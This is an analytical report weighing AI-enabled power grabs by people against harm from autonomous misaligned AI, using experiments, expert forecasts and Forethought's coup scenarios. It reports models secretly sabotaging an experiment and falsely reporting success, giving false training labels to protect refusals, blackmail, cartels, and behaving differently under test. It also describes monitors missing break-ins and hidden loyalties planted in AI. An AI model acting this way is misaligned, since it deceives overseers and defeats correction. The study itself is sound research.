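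In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company learns that its team has overruled its objections and will remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

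Twenty runs per model leave a lot of uncertainty. Gemini's 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 34% to 74%. A model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

The same researchers asked models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When Claude Mythos Preview learned that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the error rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors.

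A clearer definition of compliance cut the error rate to 6.7%, but Mythos Preview then usually declined to give a usable label. The other companies' models made far fewer errors in the original test, though the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about. Such errors are worrying because companies use AI judges to train and monitor other models.

This result also complicates the comparison between the two dangers. Claude gave false labels to protect a model's refusal to take part in surveillance. The same disposition could lead a model to obstruct a secret police force or to deceive an honest developer. The result is a laboratory example of the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

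Newer models do not always behave better. NeuronFeed reports that in a business simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also describes the model as a step back. OpenAI reports the opposite trend for its own models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol.

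### Artificial scenarios and models that recognise them

Researchers often search for the scenario that produces the worst behaviour, which pushes the measured rate up. Lynch and colleagues repeatedly rewrote their scenarios while testing particular models, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found a scenario that makes it misbehave. In *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered prizes for examples of misbehaving agents and rewarded nine of 295 submissions. They caution that provoking misbehaviour deliberately differs from finding it unprovoked. A rate from such a search applies to one unusual situation and does not measure how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary work.

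A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which lowers the measured rate of harmful behaviour. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate in the 2025 scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, Lynch and colleagues report. Anthropic had already decided not to publish full results from these scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because its outputs often mentioned being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

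The problem has grown with newer models. The news site Transformer reports that references to being tested appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's output than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the evaluation company Apollo Research concluded this made its own tests of Astra less informative. Some of Astra's apparent improvement in behaviour could therefore be limited to tests.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, if it treats the situation as a story and plays the expected villain. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it suspected a test in 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). The difference is too small, and the runs too few, to show that suspecting a test made sabotage more or less likely.

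Tests can also miss a danger because nobody thought to build the right scenario. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026, that found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Around the same time, agents running on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison may still have been correct, but it gave little warning of what a large group of agents would do.

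PowerBench's result is misleading for a similar reason. The models it tested had about twice the odds of refusing to help with a power grab when the user was an AI agent instead of a person. OpenAI's agents readily worked together in July, though a forecaster relying on PowerBench might have expected AI agents to be slow to help each other.

### From a test result to actual harm

For a capability or tendency to cause harm, a person or an AI must have access to the necessary systems, a motive to use them and an opportunity to act. Safeguards must then fail, and the action must do damage. The chance of harm is the product of the chances at each step, each given that the earlier steps have happened. If any of these chances is close to zero, harm is unlikely even if the test result was frightening.

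| Step | Powerful actor | Autonomous AI | What experiments measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Control of a capable model | Tools, passwords and permissions | Nothing, because researchers grant the access |
| Motive | A wish to do harm | A tendency to choose a harmful action | Only the AI's choices, in invented situations |
| Opportunity | Weak courts, rivals and officials | Real work that creates such a situation | Nothing |
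| Failed safeguards | A model that obeys, or a loyalty that auditors miss | Monitoring that misses or cannot stop the action | Refusals, audits and some monitoring |
| Damage | People harmed, and for how long | People harmed, and for how long | Almost nothing |

The missing numbers can matter far more than the uncertainty in a test. Suppose that agents carry out a billion tasks a year, and that one task in a million creates a conflict like the one in the sabotage scenario. At Gemini's rate of 34% to 74%, agents would commit 340 to 740 acts of secret sabotage a year. If such a conflict arose only once in a billion tasks, they would commit fewer than one a year on average. Both frequencies are invented, and no experiment shows which is closer to the truth.

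More capable models may do more harm even if they misbehave less often. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model the best-aligned it had released "by a significant margin". But Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models so far, because its greater capability let it do more damage on the rare occasions when it acted badly.

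Safeguards are easier to study, but laboratory experiments may overstate how well they work. Researchers running an experiment know what the monitor should find, so they can tell when it misses something, while a company searching its own records usually never discovers the cases it missed. Anthropic's automated search of its records for break-ins by Claude missed one from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while preparing files for METR.

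The largest gaps in the experimental evidence on powerful people concern motive and opportunity. Researchers can test whether a model will help with a coup, but they cannot experimentally vary whether a president wants one or how strong the courts are. With autonomous AI, they can at least observe the system whose choices are in question. Experiments therefore produce far more evidence about misaligned models than about ambitious leaders, and a forecaster who only counted alarming results would overrate the danger from autonomous AI.

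Even for autonomous AI, real events have sometimes influenced risk assessments more than constructed scenarios have. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures that models had reached real systems during cyber security tests.

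## What expert surveys and forecasting panels predict

Experiments mostly don't measure motives and opportunities, so forecasters have to estimate them by judgement. Two large studies, one from late 2025 and one from mid-2026, collected such judgements. Neither included a direct question about whether powerful people or autonomous AI would do more harm, so the answer has to be inferred from respondents' predictions about narrower risks.

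### How the Delphi study worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), from a team led from MIT, compares more kinds of risk. It is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Because the answers are anonymous, a famous professor's view carries no extra weight. Reading other people's reasons also helps respondents notice when they disagree only because they understood a definition differently. But further rounds can't correct an error that most of the group shares.

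Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Among those who named their employer, about 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

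The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous comments, and some changed their minds. After reading the comments, one expert revised their scores for competition between AI developers because they thought severe harms can begin with it. The form already contained each person's earlier answers, so keeping an estimate took less effort than revising it. 214 people completed all three rounds.

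The study uses the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to address them. The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points that experts gave to the highest level.

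### The estimates

The table gives the estimates that bear most closely on the dispute.

| Risk | Catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% |
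| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The figure of about 17% for misalignment is calculated from Saeri and colleagues' finding that mitigation lowers the probability of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, to 9%. The study ranks risks by their average severity across all five levels of harm, so misalignment is not in the top five. False information ranks fifth, although its probability of catastrophe is lower, at 12.8%.

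Power centralisation and misalignment most closely match the two sides of the dispute, and only about one percentage point separates them. The confidence interval for power centralisation alone is nearly 13 points wide. This interval reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts; the range of opinions within the group is much wider.

The ratings also come from different but overlapping groups. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 80 in power centralisation, and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, as Saeri and colleagues think possible, the gap between two risks' ratings partly reflects how worried each group is.

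Mitigation lowers every estimate. The probability of power centralisation falls to about 61% of its original value, misalignment to 53% and competitive dynamics to 42%. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The comparison is rough because the researchers let each expert imagine what the mitigations would be. An expert who pictured better monitoring of models would have lowered different estimates from one who pictured stronger competition law.

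Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one would occur, and adding the probabilities would not give it. That chance would be 21.5%, the highest single figure, if all the categories described the same possible event, and more than 90% if they were independent. The true figure must lie between these, because the categories overlap heavily. For example, a cyberattack by a state racing to lead in AI could count under three of the five headings in the table.

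One question avoids the problem of different raters because it let all 272 experts choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Misalignment was not in the top five. These results weakly favour the view that people are the greater danger, because only about a quarter of the experts chose even the most popular risk, roughly twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen three risks at random.

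### Why the categories do not settle the dispute

The risk with the highest probability of catastrophe, dangerous capabilities, includes both misuse and misalignment. It covers AI systems that become better at deception, cyberattacks, weapons design, persuasion or copying themselves. Under the definition the experts read, mass harm could result from malicious people, misaligned AI or a system failure. Saeri and colleagues place harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could arise in any of these ways. They acknowledge that help with making a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

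The experts' comments show that they had different dangers in mind. One based a rating for dangerous capabilities on drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine, where armies cause the harm. Another worried about novices getting help with biological weapons. When Peter Slattery, a co-author, explained the category to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, most of his examples were of human misuse, such as deepfakes, surveillance and help with chemical weapons.

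Whether misuse or misalignment ranks higher depends on how one divides this category. If all of it counts as misuse, misuse has the two highest probabilities in the study, and misalignment is about four points behind. If all of it counts as misalignment, misalignment leads by half a point, 21.5% to 21.0%. Readers cannot tell from the published data which division is closer to what the experts meant.

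The other categories do not match the dispute well either. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone individuals with commercial AI tools, so its 21.0% is not an estimate for powerful actors. The "misalignment" category includes conflict with ethical standards as well as with the goals of designers and users. One expert therefore counted an AI that was "aligned to its user but not to society", which could describe an AI that helped a dictator.

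Power centralisation covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, and the inequality that follows. One expert supported a high rating by noting that the ten largest companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500. Another imagined dominant firms using their control of computing power to drive new AI laboratories out of business. A company can gain power in these ways without anyone using an AI system for a harmful end, so ratings of this risk are even further from a forecast of coups or repression.

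Slattery told Burnham that competitive dynamics was "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race between companies might lead one of them to release a misaligned model, or lead a government to deploy an unreliable weapon. The 16.6% for competitive dynamics therefore belongs to neither side, because adding it to either would count some of the same disasters twice.

### What counts as a catastrophe

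In the Delphi study, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, experts who expected several types of harm were to use the highest severity level reached by any one type, so financial losses alone could make an outcome catastrophic.

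The financial threshold is much lower than the one for deaths. At $10 million per life, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would only have to be out of work for a year for the loss to count as catastrophic, even though society as a whole might be flourishing. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* nevertheless opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The experts gave no separate probability for deaths on that scale.

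At least one expert also seems to have used the wrong threshold, putting the losses from AI scams above "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year" in a comment on fraud. The actual threshold was $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues had raised it from $10 billion after trying out the survey on six people, because losses from some risks already exceeded $10 billion a year. Errors like this would raise the estimates for fraud and cyberattacks more than those for misalignment, because large financial losses from fraud and cyberattacks are easy to imagine.

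The study sets a higher threshold for political harm. The breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover count as "severe", one level below "catastrophic", which requires global democratic collapse or locked-in authoritarian rule. An AI-enabled coup in one country might therefore not count as a catastrophe unless it was permanent or did enough damage of another kind. For anyone who regards the loss of democracy in a large country as catastrophic, the study probably understates the danger from powerful people.

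### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The other study comes from a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on world events) and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was about major risks. The organisers published the main results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

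On one question, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on the 38 questions it examined, so their past accuracy gives no strong reason to prefer either group's figure.

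Experts and superforecasters both estimated that, if the event happens at all, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the chance that it happens at all gives rough probabilities for those years. For experts, the chance by 2035 is 0.62 × 0.50, or 31%. The figures for the end of 2036 assume a constant hazard rate between 2035 and 2050.

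| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2036 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15.5% | 31% | 34% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 17.5% | 35% | 38% | 70% |

According to these forecasts, the chance of at least one such event in the next decade is a little over a third. The experts' forecasts imply that, if no such event has happened yet, the chance of one is about 3% a year until the end of 2031, 5% from then until 2035, and 4% afterwards. The respondents therefore seem to expect the danger to be greatest in the early 2030s, although small changes in the rounded answers could remove that peak.

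Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Suppose three forecasters give the event a 20%, 62% and 90% chance of happening by 2050. If it does happen by then, they give it a 90%, 50% and 10% chance, respectively, of happening by 2035. The medians, 62% and 50%, multiply to 31%. But the forecasters' own chances for 2035 are 18%, 31% and 9%, with a median of 18%. The estimate for the real panel could be too high or too low by a similar amount.

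### The causes that forecasters named

Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Much of the list fits misuse, because people also order military strikes and launch most cyberattacks. The low position of deliberate weaponisation is therefore weak evidence that forecasters worry less about people than about machines. The infrastructure errors and transport accidents mostly belong to a separate category, accidents, rather than to misuse or autonomous AI.

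| Cause named by forecasters | Main source of harm | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | Accident | An agent that knowingly causes damage nobody wanted |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse by states or criminals | Agents that attack without orders |
| Military systems | Powerful actors | A weapon that malfunctions or acts outside its orders |
| Transport accidents | Accident | A person who deliberately causes a crash |
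| Deliberate weaponisation | Misuse by people of any rank | None |

The exception for cyberattacks became more important a month after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some forecasters may already have had autonomous attacks in mind, but none could have considered this one.

The list is also a better guide to smaller disasters than to the largest ones. If each life is again valued at $10 million, the threshold of 50 deaths equals $500 million, or 1/200 of the alternative threshold of $100 billion, so a single airliner crash caused by AI could qualify. The most likely causes of an event that size may differ from those of one that kills millions.

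How to interpret the forecast also depends on what it means for AI to "drive" an event. The US strike on the school in Minab killed at least 157 people less than three months before the survey opened. If AI-assisted targeting is enough to make such a strike AI-driven, at least one such event has arguably already happened, and a 62% chance of another within 24 years looks low. If AI must be the main cause, Minab may not qualify. The definition matters more for harm by armies than for, say, a power cut caused by an AI controller, because an army can usually point to a person who approved the attack.

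### Slow and rapid progress

The panel also made forecasts for two possible futures. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while if it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. The panel then estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

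| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all global catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. If the hazard rate is constant between 2030 and 2050, the chance by the end of 2036 is about 0.4% with slow progress and 2.2% with rapid progress. The speed of AI progress therefore affects these forecasts more than most disagreements about who will misuse AI.

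Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe a disaster would become. Some expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

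The catastrophe question grouped harm by people using AI with harm by AI acting on its own, so a plague that an army designed with AI and an attack by autonomous AI systems would both count. A forecaster who attributes two thirds of global catastrophic risk to AI may therefore believe that nearly all of that AI risk comes from people. Some respondents gave AI a large share because they expected it to play a part in almost every route to catastrophe, including wars that people start. Others thought many of the dangers that do not involve AI would remain large.

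### Forecasts about democracy and cybercrime

The panel's question on democracy comes closest to forecasting what rulers will do. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index now classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. When given no AI scenario, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected about the same number in 2040. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five. Reaching four would mean at least two of the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada becoming authoritarian. Experts who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

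On the same assumption of rapid progress, the catastrophe forecasts imply about a 3% chance that an AI-related disaster kills a tenth of humanity by 2040. The experts therefore consider the loss of two large democracies about eight times as likely as such a disaster. The ratio would be higher if it counted only disasters caused by autonomous AI, since people would cause some AI-related disasters.

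This is the clearest evidence in either study that powerful people are the greater danger, but it has two weaknesses. First, a country can become authoritarian without any help from AI, and respondents did not estimate how often AI would be responsible. Second, the events differ in size. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, and someone who considers those deaths more than eight times as bad as two lost democracies would still expect more harm from the disaster, at least before excluding the share of that harm caused by people.

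The cybercrime forecasts come closer to measuring the harm that AI adds. In 2025, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. For 2031, the median expert forecast was $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. If the scenarios differed only in AI progress, faster progress would add $24 billion in losses that year. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in the rapid scenario.

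Cybercrime losses rose by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The expert forecasts imply slower growth, about 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress. Respondents expected AI to increase losses mainly through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. These are mostly the tools of ordinary criminals, so the losses would add to total AI harm without counting as harm caused by either powerful people or autonomous AI.

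The panel that gave the high risk estimates also expects rapid progress to bring benefits. In its next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario included a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

### Where respondents agree and disagree

Experts were already worried about rulers' use of AI before agents became common. In autumn 2023, a large survey asked AI researchers with recent publications at leading venues how much concern various scenarios deserved. About 73% thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said so of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. False information ranked highest, at 86%. Scenarios in which an AI system has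 the wrong goals were not among the five of most concern. The researchers were rating concern rather than probability, and they did so when AI systems could do far less without supervision.

The Delphi experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues found particularly strong disagreement over misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical frequency on which to base an estimate. An average can hide this disagreement. If 60 of 80 experts gave a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 20 gave it 57%, the average would be 18%, the same as for power centralisation, even though no expert in the group gave that estimate.

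The disagreement over misalignment is partly about whether AI can have goals. Some experts thought current systems did not, and one attributed any harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Another replied that a goal does not have to be anything like a human desire. A coding agent that deletes a live database while completing a subtask has pursued a goal in this sense, and the same mistake in a national passenger records system would cause chaos.

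Experts who accepted that AI could pursue harmful goals expected different kinds of harm. One predicted that by 2030 leading models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a long and sophisticated attack on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow agents to cause smaller economic and social harms, and therefore gave less weight to extreme outcomes. On the second view, autonomous AI could cause the largest number of harmful events without being the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

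The Delphi experts agreed more about who should prevent harm. For nearly all 24 risks, they assigned high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Because responsibility also included the ability and duty to address a risk, these ratings are not a prediction that powerful people will cause the harm. One expert objected to giving regulators a high score for fraud, comparing them to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes that come before them.

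A much more alarming result comes from a survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, where 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. That figure is the share of respondents who expected this outcome, not the probability they gave it. For example, if each of them thought it 60% likely and everyone else thought it 2% likely, the average probability would be about 21% and the median 2%.

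In the same survey, 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the US and China, a larger share than expected people to lose control of AI. The two percentages don't measure which danger respondents thought would do more harm, because a higher risk of escalation may never lead to war, while permanent loss of control would itself be an extreme outcome.

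## The argument that powerful people are the greater danger

The Delphi experts thought catastrophe about as likely from the centralisation of power as from misalignment. Their ratings do not explain why AI should make powerful people more dangerous than they have always been. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed explanation. Its argument has four steps:

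1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them.
2. AI will become able to replace those people, including soldiers, officials and engineers.
3. A leader who commands obedient AI no longer has to worry that people will refuse.
4. Some leaders will use this freedom to seize power or to abuse the power they have.

History supports the claims about cooperation and motive fairly well. The main doubts are whether AI will be able to replace soldiers and officials by 2036, and whether it will obey one person if it does.

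### Why rulers need helpers

Even a dictator needs other people to collect taxes and carry guns. Those people can strike, leak secrets or refuse orders, so a ruler has to keep enough of them content.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson summarises a theory of coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers do not want to fight each other, so each tries to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the army supports them, and wait. If nobody objects, soldiers conclude that everyone else has accepted the new government, and they accept it too. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest prefer the old government, because opponents of the coup cannot safely find out how many others agree with them.

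The new rulers still need a working country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. Mass protest can also succeed because soldiers may not fire on a crowd, and a ruler who doubts their obedience will hesitate to give the order.

Refusal is an unreliable check, though. Twentieth-century states found enough soldiers, police and clerks to murder millions of people. Where a regime's servants already obey, replacing them with machines adds little to its power to kill. AI would make the most difference in countries where soldiers and officials would now refuse such orders, which include the established democracies.

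### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A leader can most directly escape the need for helpers by openly replacing them with AI systems that answer to him. He may do this without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want further ethical limits, but managers say these would harm productivity. In another scenario, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which the robots should obey when the two conflict.

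Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operator is responsible for keeping within the law. That is reasonable for a missile, but if a machine can do everything a soldier does, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that American law might even permit a robot army that obeys only the president. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, but it was written without robot armies in mind. He thinks such an army would clearly violate its spirit, but he is not confident that the text rules it out.

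AI systems could also be trained to refuse orders. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview republished from the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Davidson suggests that AI trained to follow the law and report suspicious activity might resist misuse better than people do, because it would be harder to intimidate. AI therefore does not necessarily remove the check that refusal provides, but a few people would decide in advance what AI soldiers will and will not do, instead of thousands of human soldiers deciding on the day whether to obey. The experiments on obedience are only somewhat reassuring, since models that refused to design a surveillance system usually still fixed bugs in one.

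This mechanism also requires much better technology. The report assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. According to the report, many researchers and industry leaders thought in 2025 that AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. AI has progressed more slowly in robotics than in coding and research, so obedient robot armies may arrive later than the other capabilities.

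Davidson thinks a plotter would not need to automate the whole army, because it would be enough for 10% of the forces to be loyal if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. He told 80,000 Hours that as few as 10,000 drones might seize the main targets and intimidate the right people. That number is a guess, and it depends on the regular army not retaking everything soon afterwards.

### Hidden loyalties

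Someone who cannot openly demand obedience might seek it secretly. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a model that seems to serve everyone but favours him when it matters. That model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, and later models do the same, until an army buys weapons controlled by one of them. Even if the army tests the weapons carefully, it could be checking years too late, because the loyalty was built into a much earlier model.

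Davidson argues that hidden loyalties are technically more plausible than scheming, in which an AI develops a secret agenda that nobody gave it. Scheming would have to arise by accident and escape notice, whereas a whole research effort could be devoted to creating a hidden loyalty. This is a good argument about technical difficulty, but it does not settle which is more likely overall, because a hidden loyalty also requires a person who wants one and can order it without being caught.

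The plotter would face serious obstacles, several of which Davidson described on AXRP. Someone might test a stored copy of the model five years later with a better method and find the loyalty. An army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems on different equipment, and the loyalty would have to survive in enough of them while military contractors reviewed the designs. The plotter might not know until late whether the plan would work. A president who openly demands loyal systems does not face a comparable risk of exposure.

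Auditors may also miss planted loyalties, as they often did in the experiments. Davidson's preferred protection is to have at least two companies build advanced AI independently. Each company's AI could then inspect the other's, and an army could let one system control a robot while the other was able to shut it down.

Competition between companies offers more protection against people plotting to seize power than against misaligned AI. If one chief executive secretly makes his company's AI loyal to himself, that gives little reason to think his rivals have done the same, and they would hardly want to help him rule. But if one company's training methods accidentally produce a power-seeking AI, other companies with similar methods may well have produced one too.

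### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than anyone else. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if such systems need no more computation than a human brain. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people working out how to seize control. They could look for gaps in the constitution, design weapons or break into military networks.

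The advantage would largely disappear if everyone had similar AI, because courts, opposition parties and rival companies could use theirs to spot the plan and block it. The report accepts this, so the disagreement is about how widely companies and governments will share the best systems. Access could narrow if rising costs leave fewer companies able to compete, if the first company to automate AI research pulls far ahead, or if a government merges the leading projects to protect them from foreign spies. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months would matter much more if progress accelerated.

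In a mild example from the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and limited it to its own staff and selected outside organisations, some of which used it to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. One company decided who could prepare for a new danger. But by mid-June it had released a later Mythos model, so the restriction did not produce a lasting monopoly.

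It is also unclear how much political power better AI would bring. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he doubts AI will gain the ability to persuade anyone of anything, since people mostly rely on sources they have trusted for years. He expects skill at political strategy to develop later than skill at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training.

Sharing all AI capabilities would create other dangers, because terrorists and hostile states could use them too. Forethought therefore recommends giving fairly wide access to AI that is good at strategy, but keeping military capabilities closed and having several government bodies oversee them.

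### One route from start to finish

The simplest route to an AI-enabled coup begins with an elected head of state, who needs neither secretly loyal AI nor better AI than everyone else. Davidson outlined such a case on the AXRP podcast, using the United States as his example.

The scenario starts with a real military threat. Tension with China convinces the government that its forces will fall behind unless they automate quickly. The president insists that the new systems be under the commander-in-chief's control, as weapons always have been. Critics warn that this would make a coup possible. Supporters reply that a machine that stops to check whether an order is legal could lose a battle. The critics cannot prove that the president intends a coup, and he may not intend one yet.

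Once enough of these systems are in service, the president starts to ignore court rulings and other limits on his power. When crowds protest, he sends machines to clear the streets, which soldiers might have refused to do. He probably avoids a massacre, because he still wants people to see his government as legitimate. He dismisses officials who resist and gives their work to AI. If AI and robots can also do most jobs in the wider economy, a general strike no longer threatens him. Nobody can remove him by this point, even though no coup has been announced.

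Other people could stop a coup at several points. Legislators could refuse to fund weapons that answer to one person, and generals could insist on dividing control among many officers. Resistance is easiest early on, before the president can coerce opponents. Davidson considers early resistance the best reason to expect no coup, because power is widely spread today and nearly everyone who holds some of it would lose from one. He also warns that the danger could arise and be settled within four years, with no election in between.

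He is less confident that foreign governments would stop a coup. They rarely manage to reverse coups even in weak countries, and they would be far more reluctant to confront a nuclear power. Whistleblowers might expose a plot, but a plotter with enough obedient AI might not need a team of people. People can also be drawn into wrongdoing by small steps. At Volkswagen, a whole team worked on software that hid the cars' real emissions during official tests.

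### Coups and the slower erosion of democracy

A coup is an illegal and often sudden seizure of power. In democratic erosion, which political scientists call backsliding, an elected leader gradually weakens the courts, the press and the electoral system, often through steps that are each legal or at least defensible. Davidson's examples are Hungary in the 2010s and Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power. If the leader eventually removes the last real check, the result is an "executive coup", though it may be hard to say when it happened.

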